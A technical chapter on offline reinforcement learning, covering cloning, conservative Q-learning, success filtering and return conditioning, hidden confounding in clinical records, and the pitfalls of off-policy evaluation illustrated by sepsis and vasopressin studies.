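*H* is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With 100 situations, 10 steps and 100,000 rows, if the log comes from the best policy, C* is 1 and the limits are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for pessimistic learning. If C* is 1.1, the limits rise to 0.51 and about 0.12. More rows do not reduce the first term for cloning, because a clone copies people's mistakes however many examples it is trained on.

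No method can improve on cloning in the worst case when C* is exactly 1. Kumar and colleagues argue that human data rarely meet this condition, because people sometimes make mistakes. C* also exceeds 1 if the agent starts from different situations than the experts did.

Value learning can do better than cloning even with nearly perfect data if only a few moments are critical. A robot can approach a cup in many ways but must grasp it carefully. The agent can learn from rewards that many approaches work, while a clone spends effort on reproducing one person's approach. Value learning can also combine good parts of different episodes. If one driver takes the best route to a bridge and another takes the best route from it, the agent can learn to use both.

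In three simulated robot-arm tasks, policies cloned from a scripted expert succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trained on the same amount of noisier data succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time. That data included failures and their rewards, so CQL could learn what to avoid.

### Results on human demonstrations

The advantage is much smaller on a standard set of human demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand. Kumar and colleagues' 2022 comparison gives these results:

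| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hammer a nail | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Open a door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Turn a pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Move a ball | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers tuned CQL using only the log. Without tuning, it did worse than cloning in three tasks. With tuning, the margins of error were too large to tell which did better. The 2020 paper on CQL reported much clearer gains over cloning on similar tasks, such as 55.8 against 34.4 points on the pen task. The two papers' scores may not be directly comparable, but the difference suggests that some of CQL's early advantage came from comparing it with a weak version of cloning.

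The July 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* supports this suspicion. On human data for the pen task, plain cloning scored 25.8, and cloning with a diffusion model scored 61.1 without using any rewards. BCQ scored 68.9, but several other offline methods scored below 10. A simple clone tends to average people's actions, while a diffusion model can represent several different ones. If half the people turn the pen left and half turn it right, the average may do neither.

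Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, argue that offline value learning needs large logs that include failures and successes. Robot demonstrations are often few and almost all successful. Their method, Q2RL, starts with a clone trained to imitate the demonstrations and assumes that people choose better actions more often. It then makes a rough estimate of each action's value from the clone's probabilities and the rewards from some practice runs.

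The robot keeps practising with two policies, the clone and one that it improves by reinforcement learning. At each step, both policies propose an action and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value. After one to two hours of practice, real robots succeeded up to 3.75 times as often as the original clone. These results depend on new trials, which provide corrections that a fixed log lacks.

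### Results on hospital records

Such trials are harder to run with patients, and recent medical systems add further restrictions. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined BCQ with another pessimistic method, using data from 36,570 hospital stays. Each day, the agent decided whether to give a drug that removes excess fluid. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 60 groups and left the decision to clinicians in the 36 where it seemed to matter little. In 22 of the other 24, the agent recommended what most clinicians did.

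The agent departed from the majority in only two groups, where it always recommended the drug. Clinicians gave the drug about a third of the time in those groups, so the log had hundreds of examples of the recommended action. Lee and colleagues estimated that the policy would reduce deaths from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the uncertainty range just includes no reduction. When they removed the rule that left decisions to clinicians, they found no policy they could evaluate reliably, even with BCQ and pessimism still in place.

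Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used CQL to choose daily steroid doses. They trained the policy on 3,070 patients and tested it on 372 from another database. The policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day in intensive care, the policy's rate was 55.4% and the clinicians' was 62.8% in the main data. In the other database, the rates were 21.5% and 46.5%.

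The recommendation may be right, since trials of steroids for sepsis have had mixed results. But, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, CQL cannot remove the bias that comes from how doctors chose treatments, so hidden differences in severity may still make steroids look worse than they are. The study also excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so its data can include many days without the drug but provide little information about patients who never need it.

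### Why caution about rare actions does not remove confounding

Each treatment in the clinic example has 500 rows, so neither is rare and BCQ would propose both. A penalty based on the number of rows would be the same for both, so a pessimistic agent would still give everyone the weak treatment. More rows would only shrink the penalties. Forcing the agent to use each treatment as often as the doctors did would turn it into a clone that picks treatments at random.

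*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three reasons for uncertainty about an action's value: outcomes vary by chance, the log contains limited data, and different hidden factors could have produced the same log. The paper calls the last one delphic uncertainty, which remains even with infinite data.

Their method trains several models of how the log could have arisen, each with its own hidden factor. It then lowers the value of each action by the variance of the models' estimates times λ, the strength of the penalty. Suppose one model of the clinic has no hidden factor and estimates death rates of 18.2% for the strong treatment and 7.6% for the weak one. Another includes the true severity and estimates 11% and 22%. Both fit the log perfectly, but their estimates differ more for the weak treatment,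 so it gets the larger penalty. If λ is above about 27, the agent correctly switches to the strong treatment.

This depends on which models the method happens to find. Other models that fit the clinic's log make the strong treatment look far worse, and including them could reverse the choice. Pace and colleagues train only a sample of the possible models. They report better policies than ordinary methods produce, both in a sepsis simulator and on real health records, but no one can tell from the records alone whether the sample was good enough.

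*Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) uses additional measurements instead. It estimates bridge functions, as in the example with two blood tests, and applies pessimism to the remaining uncertainty in those estimates.

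## Copying only the decisions that turned out well

Offline reinforcement learning has to estimate the value of actions, and its estimates are least reliable where the log has few examples. Two simpler methods avoid estimating values. Success filtering trains a clone only on the episodes that ended well. Return conditioning uses every episode but gives the model the episode's total reward, or return, as an extra input, so the model learns which actions went with which returns. When the agent is in use, its developers enter a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts.

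If the only results are success and failure, both methods have the same target policy, P(*a* | *s*, success). This is how often people took action *a* in situation *s*, counting only episodes that ended in success. A football coach who studies only the team's wins is filtering in this way, and some of those wins may have been due to the opposing goalkeeper's mistake.

### Filtering in language-model training

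Developers of language models know success filtering as "rejection-sampling fine-tuning." A model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and the developers train a model on the attempts that passed. *Marathoner* (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 software tasks through each of three agent programs, then trained a smaller model on the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

Much of the benefit of training only on good examples can come from leaving out the bad ones. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across five tests before further training. Training on unfiltered runs cut this average to 0.205, while training on filtered runs raised it slightly, to 0.421.

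A failed run can still contain many good steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a second model to mark the wrong steps in failed coding runs. They kept those steps as context during training but did not train their model to reproduce them. This raised the share of software problems the model solved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% when they discarded failed runs entirely.

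The filter also passes on any habit it does not check for. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes agents that talked over the user. The developers rejected runs with more than 120 words before the final answer, but most of the remaining runs were close to that limit. Training on them reduced the median length only from 101 words to 97.

A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that reach the right answer through a step with no logical connection to what came before. To reduce such cases, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) used a second model to assess the reasoning and favoured questions on which several attempts agreed, since a lucky guess is less likely to recur. About a million examples passed these checks.

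### When a good result was luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how return conditioning goes wrong when results depend partly on chance. In its simplest example, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. The smaller gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, so it averages −2.5. The actions in the log were chosen at random, each a third of the time.

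In 300 episodes, about 100 take the safe action and get 1. Another 100 take the small gamble, and 50 of those also get 1. A third of the episodes with a reward of 1 are therefore gambles. An agent asked for a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time too, and its average reward is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17.

More data would not help. Among the episodes with a return of 1, the small gamble never loses, because every episode in which it lost has a different return.

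Paster and colleagues compared return conditioning with their own method, ESPER, and with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of poorly supported actions. The highest possible average is 1 in each task:

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | about 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

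The paper's table gives 0.8 for return conditioning in Connect Four, but this is probably a misprint, because the text gives a maximum of 0.2 and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24.

Return conditioning trains an agent to imitate the recorded actions that led to a requested result, so it can copy decisions that succeeded by luck. In one set of recorded Connect Four games, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the right-hand column. Half of the games came from a nearly perfect player, and half from one who dropped every piece in that column. Both players won some games, so an agent asked for a win copied both. In 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

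Earlier tests mostly did not reveal this problem because they used simulated robots and Atari games, where the same actions nearly always lead to the same result. A sequence of actions that succeeded once in such a task will nearly always succeed again.

### Separating the choice from the luck

ESPER replaces the return of each episode with the average return of similar behaviour:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Its training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help to predict how the environment responded.
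2. A second network estimates the average return in each group.
3. A policy learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the group's average return.

In the gambling example, the network can put all the small gambles in one group, whether they won or lost. It can't separate the wins from the losses, because the group would then reveal how the gamble turned out. The small gamble therefore gets a return of −2.5 and the safe action gets 1, so an agent asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe action.

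The sorting network needs a reasonably good model of the environment to train against, and Paster and colleagues warn that the results can be sensitive to the training settings. They also corrected their original proof, so the guarantee now requires a policy that remembers the whole episode, although policies without that memory worked well in the experiments.

### Why copying successes is cautious

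In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. He proves that exact imitation of successful episodes never lowers the success rate. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

π₊(*a* | *s*) = π_β(*a* | *s*) × (success rate after *a*) / (average success rate in *s*),

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Actions that succeed more often than average become more common, and those that succeed less often become rarer. An action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero.

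The improvement can be tiny. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If people pull each arm equally often, they succeed 50% of the time. A policy that copies only their successful pulls chooses the worse arm with probability 0.495 and the better one with probability 0.505, so its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so copying only the successes achieves 1% of the possible gain.

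Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

- the proportional gain in the success rate from making this one choice by the new policy;
- the size of the change in the policy, measured by a formula called the χ² divergence;
- how much the success rate varies between the actions people took, measured as the variance divided by the square of the average.

All three are 0.0001 for the two arms. If the arms succeeded 10% and 90% of the time instead, all three would be 0.64, and the success rate would rise from 50% to 82%. Developers can calculate how much the policy changed without running it, so if it has hardly changed, they can expect little improvement.

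*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a similarly small change from success filtering in a language model trained on counting problems. The model answered 67.3% of test problems correctly before training and between 65.9% and 69.6% after one round of success filtering, depending on the training problems. Reinforcement learning on the same sets of problems gave 74.3% to 78.8%.

Those scores come from always choosing the most likely next word, which Russo's theorem does not cover. When the model chose words at random according to its probabilities, as the theorem assumes, filtering raised its accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But rewarding the model only for stating an answer in the right format raised accuracy to 60.3%, so the gain from filtering may have come largely from better formatting.

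If the procedure is repeated, the policy approaches the best one that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took, as Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. With Russo's two arms, the policy needs 230 rounds to pull the better arm 99% of the time. In longer tasks, an action's success rate also depends on what the agent does afterwards, so each round generally needs new trials with the latest policy. Chaudhry ran three rounds with new trials, which closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap between filtering and reinforcement learning.

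### Deciding what counts as success

The gambling example and Russo's theorem are compatible because they use different definitions of success. Suppose the larger gamble pays 5 half the time and loses 15 the other half, so that it averages −5. The result of copying then depends on which episodes the developers select:

| Episodes copied | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | Average reward |
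|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |
| Reward of 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Reward of 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5.00 |
| Chosen at random, favouring higher rewards | 26% | 32% | 42% | −1.69 |

An agent asked for a reward of 1 does worse on average than the safe action but much better than the logged decisions. If asked for 5, it does worse than the logged decisions, because only the large gamble ever gives a reward that high.

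Russo's guarantee applies to the random selection. To make this selection, developers rescale the rewards so that the lowest, −15, becomes 0 and the highest, 5, becomes 1. They then label each episode a success with a probability equal to its rescaled reward. For instance, a reward of 1 becomes 0.8, so an episode with that reward has an 80% chance of being labeled a success. An action with a higher success rate then also has a higher average reward.

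Selecting episodes whose reward exceeds a fixed threshold can work better than this if the threshold isn't too high. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which 99 have an average reward of 0.5 but often yield rewards close to 0 or 1. The other option reliably yields about 0.9. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable option more strongly than random labels do. If the threshold is too high, the volatile options exceed it more often than the reliable one, and the new policy does worse than choosing at random.

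### Copying the treatments of patients who survived

The theorem also assumes that the recorded decisions depended only on the recorded situation. This assumption often fails for human decisions, but it is easy to meet when a language model generates its own training examples, because developers can save everything the model had read and written at each step.

The clinic's doctors chose treatments by severity, which their log omits. The following calculation is worked out here from the invented clinic log and does not come from Russo's paper. Of the 500 patients who got the strong treatment, 409 survived, and of the 500 who got the weak one, 462 survived. A clone trained only on survivors therefore gives the strong treatment to 409 / 871 = 47.0% of patients at random. Of 1,000 similar patients, 11% would die if everyone got the strong treatment and 22% if everyone got the weak one, so the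 expected number of deaths is

0.470 × 110 + 0.530 × 220 = 168.3.

| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---:|
| The doctors | 129.0 |
| Copy of all decisions, severity missing | 165.0 |
| Copy of survivors' treatments, severity missing | 168.3 |
| Copy of survivors' treatments, severity recorded | 126.7 |

Most of the harm comes from losing the information about severity, but filtering adds to it. Mildly ill patients were more likely to survive, and most of them had received the weak treatment. Keeping only the survivors therefore favors patients who were less ill to begin with, and the clone learns to choose the weak treatment more often, even though these patients did better because their illness was mild.

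Russo's formula predicts that filtering the log that omits severity would reduce deaths from 129 to 125.8. The policy changes only slightly, as expected from the theorem, but in the wrong direction. If the log includes severity, the assumption holds and filtering leads to fewer deaths than the doctors' decisions, though only by about 2.

Optimizing harder for survival in the same log leads to more deaths. If the developers repeat the filter using the log's survival rates, the share of patients given the weak treatment approaches 100%, and deaths approach 220. ESPER would also lead to 220 deaths if it grouped patients by treatment and the developers asked for the highest average survival. ESPER removes the effect of luck that arises after a decision, but here the severity of a patient's illness influenced the decision itself.

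Data from new patients would correct the error, but slowly. If the clinic used the clone to treat 1,000 new patients, severity would no longer influence who got which treatment, and filtering their results would begin to favour the strong treatment. Even with 1,000 new patients in every round, it would take 36 rounds before 99% got the strong treatment. A randomised trial would settle the question with far fewer patients.

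The log alone does not show whether filtering will help. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which a demonstrator sees a coin land and takes action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. Every episode with action 1 succeeds and every episode with action 0 fails, so a filtered clone always takes action 1. The records are identical whether the action or the coin causes the success, but the clone always succeeds if the action causes it and succeeds only half the time, no more often than the demonstrator did, if the coin causes it.

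### Asking for survival in intensive care

*Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies return conditioning to hospital records. The researchers trained a model to predict the doses that clinicians gave patients with sepsis. Its inputs include the patient's condition, earlier treatments and whether the patient eventually survived. To get a dose recommendation for a new patient, the researchers set the outcome to survival. Clinicians can also enter the improvement they want in the patient's condition over the next few hours.

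These records contain measures of severity, so the problem should be smaller than in the clinic example. But the model may still favour doses that clinicians gave to patients who, for reasons missing from the record, looked likely to recover. *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment* (2024) trains an agent on bad outcomes as well as good ones, and uses a separate model to predict whether a patient will survive. The agent then has evidence about failed treatments, but not about why clinicians chose them.

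Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinSDT*, point out that patients with similar measurements may need different treatment, depending on their risks and how they have responded so far. Their system adds written descriptions of each patient's condition, recent response and current risks to a return-conditioned model. Fixed rules generate these descriptions from the recorded data, so the descriptions may make patterns in the record easier to learn, but they cannot include anything a clinician noticed and did not write down.

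## Why the same records can approve a bad policy

Before a hospital uses a learned policy, someone has to judge how patients would do under it. Researchers usually estimate this from old records of decisions made under a different policy, which is called off-policy evaluation. But records that misled the agent can mislead the evaluation in the same way.

Many evaluation methods use importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight. For a single decision, the weight is

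π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_β(*a* | *s*),

the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors gave to it. The analyst multiplies each patient's outcome by the weight and averages over all patients. Patients whose treatment the new policy favours more than the doctors did count for more.

The clinic's log does not show severity, so an analyst would estimate that the doctors chose each treatment with probability 0.5. If the new policy gives everyone the weak treatment, the 500 patients who got it each have a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the others have a weight of 0. The 38 deaths among those 500 are therefore counted twice, which gives an estimate of 76 deaths per 1,000 patients, though 220 would die. For the doctors' own policy, every weight is 1, and the estimate of 129 deaths per 1,000 is correct.

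An analyst who trusted these estimates would replace the doctors with a policy under which 91 more patients per 1,000 die. New records from the same doctors would give about the same estimates.

### Why few records count in a long treatment

When doctors make a series of decisions, the weight of a patient's record is the product of the ratios at every step:

*w* = Π over *t* of π_new(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

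If the new policy always picks the same dose in a given situation, its probability for any other dose is 0. If the recorded dose differs from the policy's choice even once, the whole product becomes 0 and the patient's record no longer counts.

If doctors choose the policy's dose 80% of the time, they match it in all 13 decisions for 0.8¹³ = 5.5% of patients. If they choose it half the time, they match it in all 13 for only 1 patient in 8,192, and that patient's record gets a weight of 8,192. If one of 3,855 patients matches and survives, and survival earns a reward of 100, the estimate would be 8,192 × 100 / 3,855 = 213, though no policy can score above 100.

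Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. But if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome. The method is biased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the number of matching records grows.

The effective sample size indicates how many records an estimate really depends on. A common formula is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). If 100 records have equal weights, the result is 100. If one record has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, the result is about 3.9.

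### Estimates that favoured no treatment

Gottesman and colleagues, whose sepsis agent recommended minimal treatment for some of the sickest patients, also studied how well such policies can be evaluated. They randomly split their 19,275 intensive-care patients into training and test sets 50 times. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in a test set had a weight above zero under the learned policy. These patients averaged about 15 hours in intensive care, compared with 52 hours for patients in general. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

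The researchers compared several estimators on a scale where survival scored 100 and death −100, with later rewards counting for less. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30. Importance sampling without the weighted correction was wrong by many orders of magnitude. A method that simulated patients with a model learned from the records put the new policy at about 70. A value of 50 already corresponds to no deaths, so 70 would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

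The weighted methods gave more believable values but could not reliably rank the policies. One that combined weights with the patient model rated the learned policy above the doctors, random treatment and no treatment, but its estimates varied widely and were still somewhat inflated by the model's overestimates. Without the model, the learned policy no longer came out ahead, and treating no one seemed best. The no-treatment policy was judged only on the records of patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

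The policy also depended on chance. Gottesman and colleagues had sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups with a method that starts from random group centres, and treated each group as one situation. When they reran the method from four other random starts, the resulting policies agreed with the original recommendations only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Some of the disagreement may be harmless if several doses work about equally well. But an evaluation that cannot distinguish no treatment from good treatment is unlikely to show which policy to use.

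### Three effective records and two opposite verdicts

A more recent study shows how much the choice of evaluation method can matter. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained an agent to choose doses of a sedative for intensive-care patients. They evaluated it with weighted importance sampling and with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the value of each action much as Q-learning does, but follows the new policy's choices instead of taking the maximum. Higher values are better:

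| Data and method | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main data, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 |
| Main data, importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 |
| Hospital in another country, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 |
| Hospital in another country, importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 |

On the main data, the two methods give different answers about whether the agent is better than the doctors. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, and its interval for the learned policy ran from −3.2 to 1.2, so its result is weak evidence. In the second hospital, the effective sample size was 8 out of 274.

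Fitted Q-evaluation had narrow intervals, but it did badly at estimating the value of the doctors' own policy, which should be easy because the records show how their patients did. Across five parts of the main data, importance sampling put that value between 0.270 and 0.292, while the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation ranged from −0.570 to 0.436. Its favourable estimate for an untried policy is therefore weak evidence, and the paper calls for further evaluation.

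### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported that its treatments had a reliably higher value, on average, than doctors' treatments. Using records from 128 other hospitals, they estimated this value at 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

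In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original paper. They argued that the evaluation ignored the hardest cases. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. But if the AI Clinician would have chosen a different treatment, that patient's record has almost no weight in its score.

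They also criticised the use of four-hour summaries. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, and a doctor can restore it with vasopressors, within the same four hours. The summary may then show normal blood pressure together with the drug, so an agent could learn to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

Jeter and colleagues re-created the method with 5,366 patients. Their version had a high estimated value, but the agent advised no treatment while one patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

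Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading, because it came only from the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explained the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to actions that doctors took fairly often. Under the doctors' policy, their patient model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data.

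The reply is persuasive about the re-creation, which used a different model and far fewer patients. The doctors in the example themselves left the patient's blood pressure very low for more than 10 hours, so something missing from the record may explain the case.

The reply is less persuasive about the evaluation. Recommending more drugs than doctors gave does not show that the estimate is unbiased. By the reply's count, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the model's 750 patient groups, so in the other 237 they took it 5% of the time or less. If a policy always chooses such a rare action, every match has a weight of at least 20, and three matches in a row have a combined weight of at least 8,000. A few patients can then determine much of the result. The accurate mortality prediction does not show that the estimate is unbiased either, because it concerns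 the doctors' policy. The clinic's log also gives the correct figure of 129 deaths for its doctors, but it gives an estimate of 76 for a policy under which 220 would die.

The finding about matching doses has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of graph for their own policy, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But random treatment and no treatment produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, so patients whose doses are far from zero are also the most likely to die. In the clinic, 7.6% of patients died when their treatment matched the policy of weak treatment for everyone, compared with 18.2% of the rest.

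Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another flaw in their graph. It averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed prospective testing on new cases. Komorowski and two of the other developers had co-written Gottesman and colleagues' warning about evaluation.

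### What sepsis records may not reveal

Intensive care data leave out the reasons for some decisions. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave these drugs to only about 40% of such patients, and less often in the last 10 hours. The researchers note that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary treatment, and that the data did not include these decisions. When a patient dies after such a decision, the record shows a death without vasopressors, which can make the drugs look more useful than they are.

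The records may also contain little information about which dose is better. For *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (2024), Park, Sivaraman and Perer trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models' accuracy barely changed when the patients' treatments were added as inputs, or when the real doses were randomly swapped for those of other patients. Perhaps the doses that doctors chose differed too little to affect the outcome, or the models failed to use the information. If the first explanation is right, large differences between the estimated values of policies probably reflect something other than the treatments.

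### A rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a 2025 study, had much more data and a narrower question. Doctors treating septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained an agent on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The agent's reward combined survival with short-term measures such as blood pressure and the dose of norepinephrine.

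The researchers then tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Doctors started vasopressin in 31% of the outside patients, while the rule would have started it in 87%. The rule would also have started it when patients were on less norepinephrine, at a median dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

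The rule's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the advantage was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

The researchers also compared hours in which doctors acted as the rule recommended with hours in which they did not, adjusting for the patients' recorded condition. This comparison uses more of the data, because one disagreement does not remove a patient. In the outside data, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care followed the rule, an odds ratio of 0.81. The result was consistent across the three outside datasets, but it weakened when the researchers changed the analysis:

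| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main result, three outside datasets | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and unit features added, Pennsylvania data | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Later rewards count for less (γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99) | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not statistically significant |

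### How much hidden confounding would explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46. An E-value is the smallest strength at which a hidden factor could fully explain a result, if it were equally strongly related to the treatment and to the outcome. The standard formula is

E = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)),

where *R* is the risk ratio, turned upside down if it is below 1. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is a rough substitute for the risk ratio. Here that gives √0.81 = 0.9, so *R* is 1/0.9 = 1.11 and E is 1.46.

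To account for the estimate, a hidden factor would have to be 1.46 times as common where care followed the rule and reduce the risk of death by the same ratio, which is not the same as making survival 1.46 times as likely. The same formula, applied to the interval's upper end of 0.91, shows that a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval include no effect. In the clinic example, severely ill patients were 9 times as likely to get the strong treatment and, on the same treatment, 10 times as likely to die.

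More vigilant care could be such a factor, and Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of it. They ran two checks for false associations. In the first, following the rule was unrelated to whether patients died in an odd or an even time block. This is some evidence against errors in the calculation, but the check could not detect the effect of vigilant care, which would be the same in odd and even blocks. In the second, starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, whatever the patient's condition, was not associated with lower mortality. This is better evidence that early use of the drug is not merely a sign of good care.

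Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, praise the study's outside validation and many checks, but list several influences that it did not record, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. They also question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, 20 reductions could offset a death.

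Murray and colleagues also argue that the simple rules OVISS used for comparison made the agent look better. One rule started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, well above the range in which guidelines suggest adding it. They propose a threshold of 0.25 instead. If a rule with that threshold did as well as the agent, doctors could start vasopressin earlier and would not need the agent.

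### What trials of the drug found

Vasopressin looks less favourable in randomised trials. Murray and colleagues cite pooled results with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with a small benefit or none. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reviews two of the main trials, VASST and VANISH, neither of which found lower mortality overall.

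These results do not refute OVISS. The trials tested whether adding or substituting vasopressin helped, not whether a particular rule gave the right time to start it, and an odds ratio is not directly comparable with a relative risk. In VASST, 35.8% of less severely ill patients who received vasopressin died within 90 days, compared with 46.1% of those who received norepinephrine alone. That difference fits with starting vasopressin earlier, though a difference in one subgroup may be due to chance.

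The VASSPR trial tests the timing more directly. It compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4, and assigns these strategies to whole hospitals, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. The trial can show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether the OVISS agent chooses the right moment for each patient.

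### Making an evaluation more trustworthy

The clinic's evaluation would have been correct if the log had included the probability of each treatment. Suppose a computer had assigned treatments with the doctors' probabilities and saved the probability for every patient. A severely ill patient had a 10% chance of the weak treatment, so each one who got it has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. For mildly ill patients, the weight is 1/0.9 = 1.11. The estimate for giving everyone the weak treatment is then

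20 × 10 + 18 × 1.11 = 220 deaths per 1,000,

which is the true number, even though the log still has no column for severity. Doctors cannot usually state such probabilities. But where they consider two treatments equally acceptable, a hospital could let a computer choose at random and record the odds.

Analysts working with older records can at least check how much the new policy overlaps with the doctors' decisions. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights and keeping to policies similar to what doctors already do. They also suggest policies that allow several actions and leave the final choice to the doctor. If doctors choose one of the allowed doses 90% of the time, about 25% of patients receive treatment that matches the policy at all 13 decisions, compared with 0.01% if the policy allows a single dose that doctors choose half the time.

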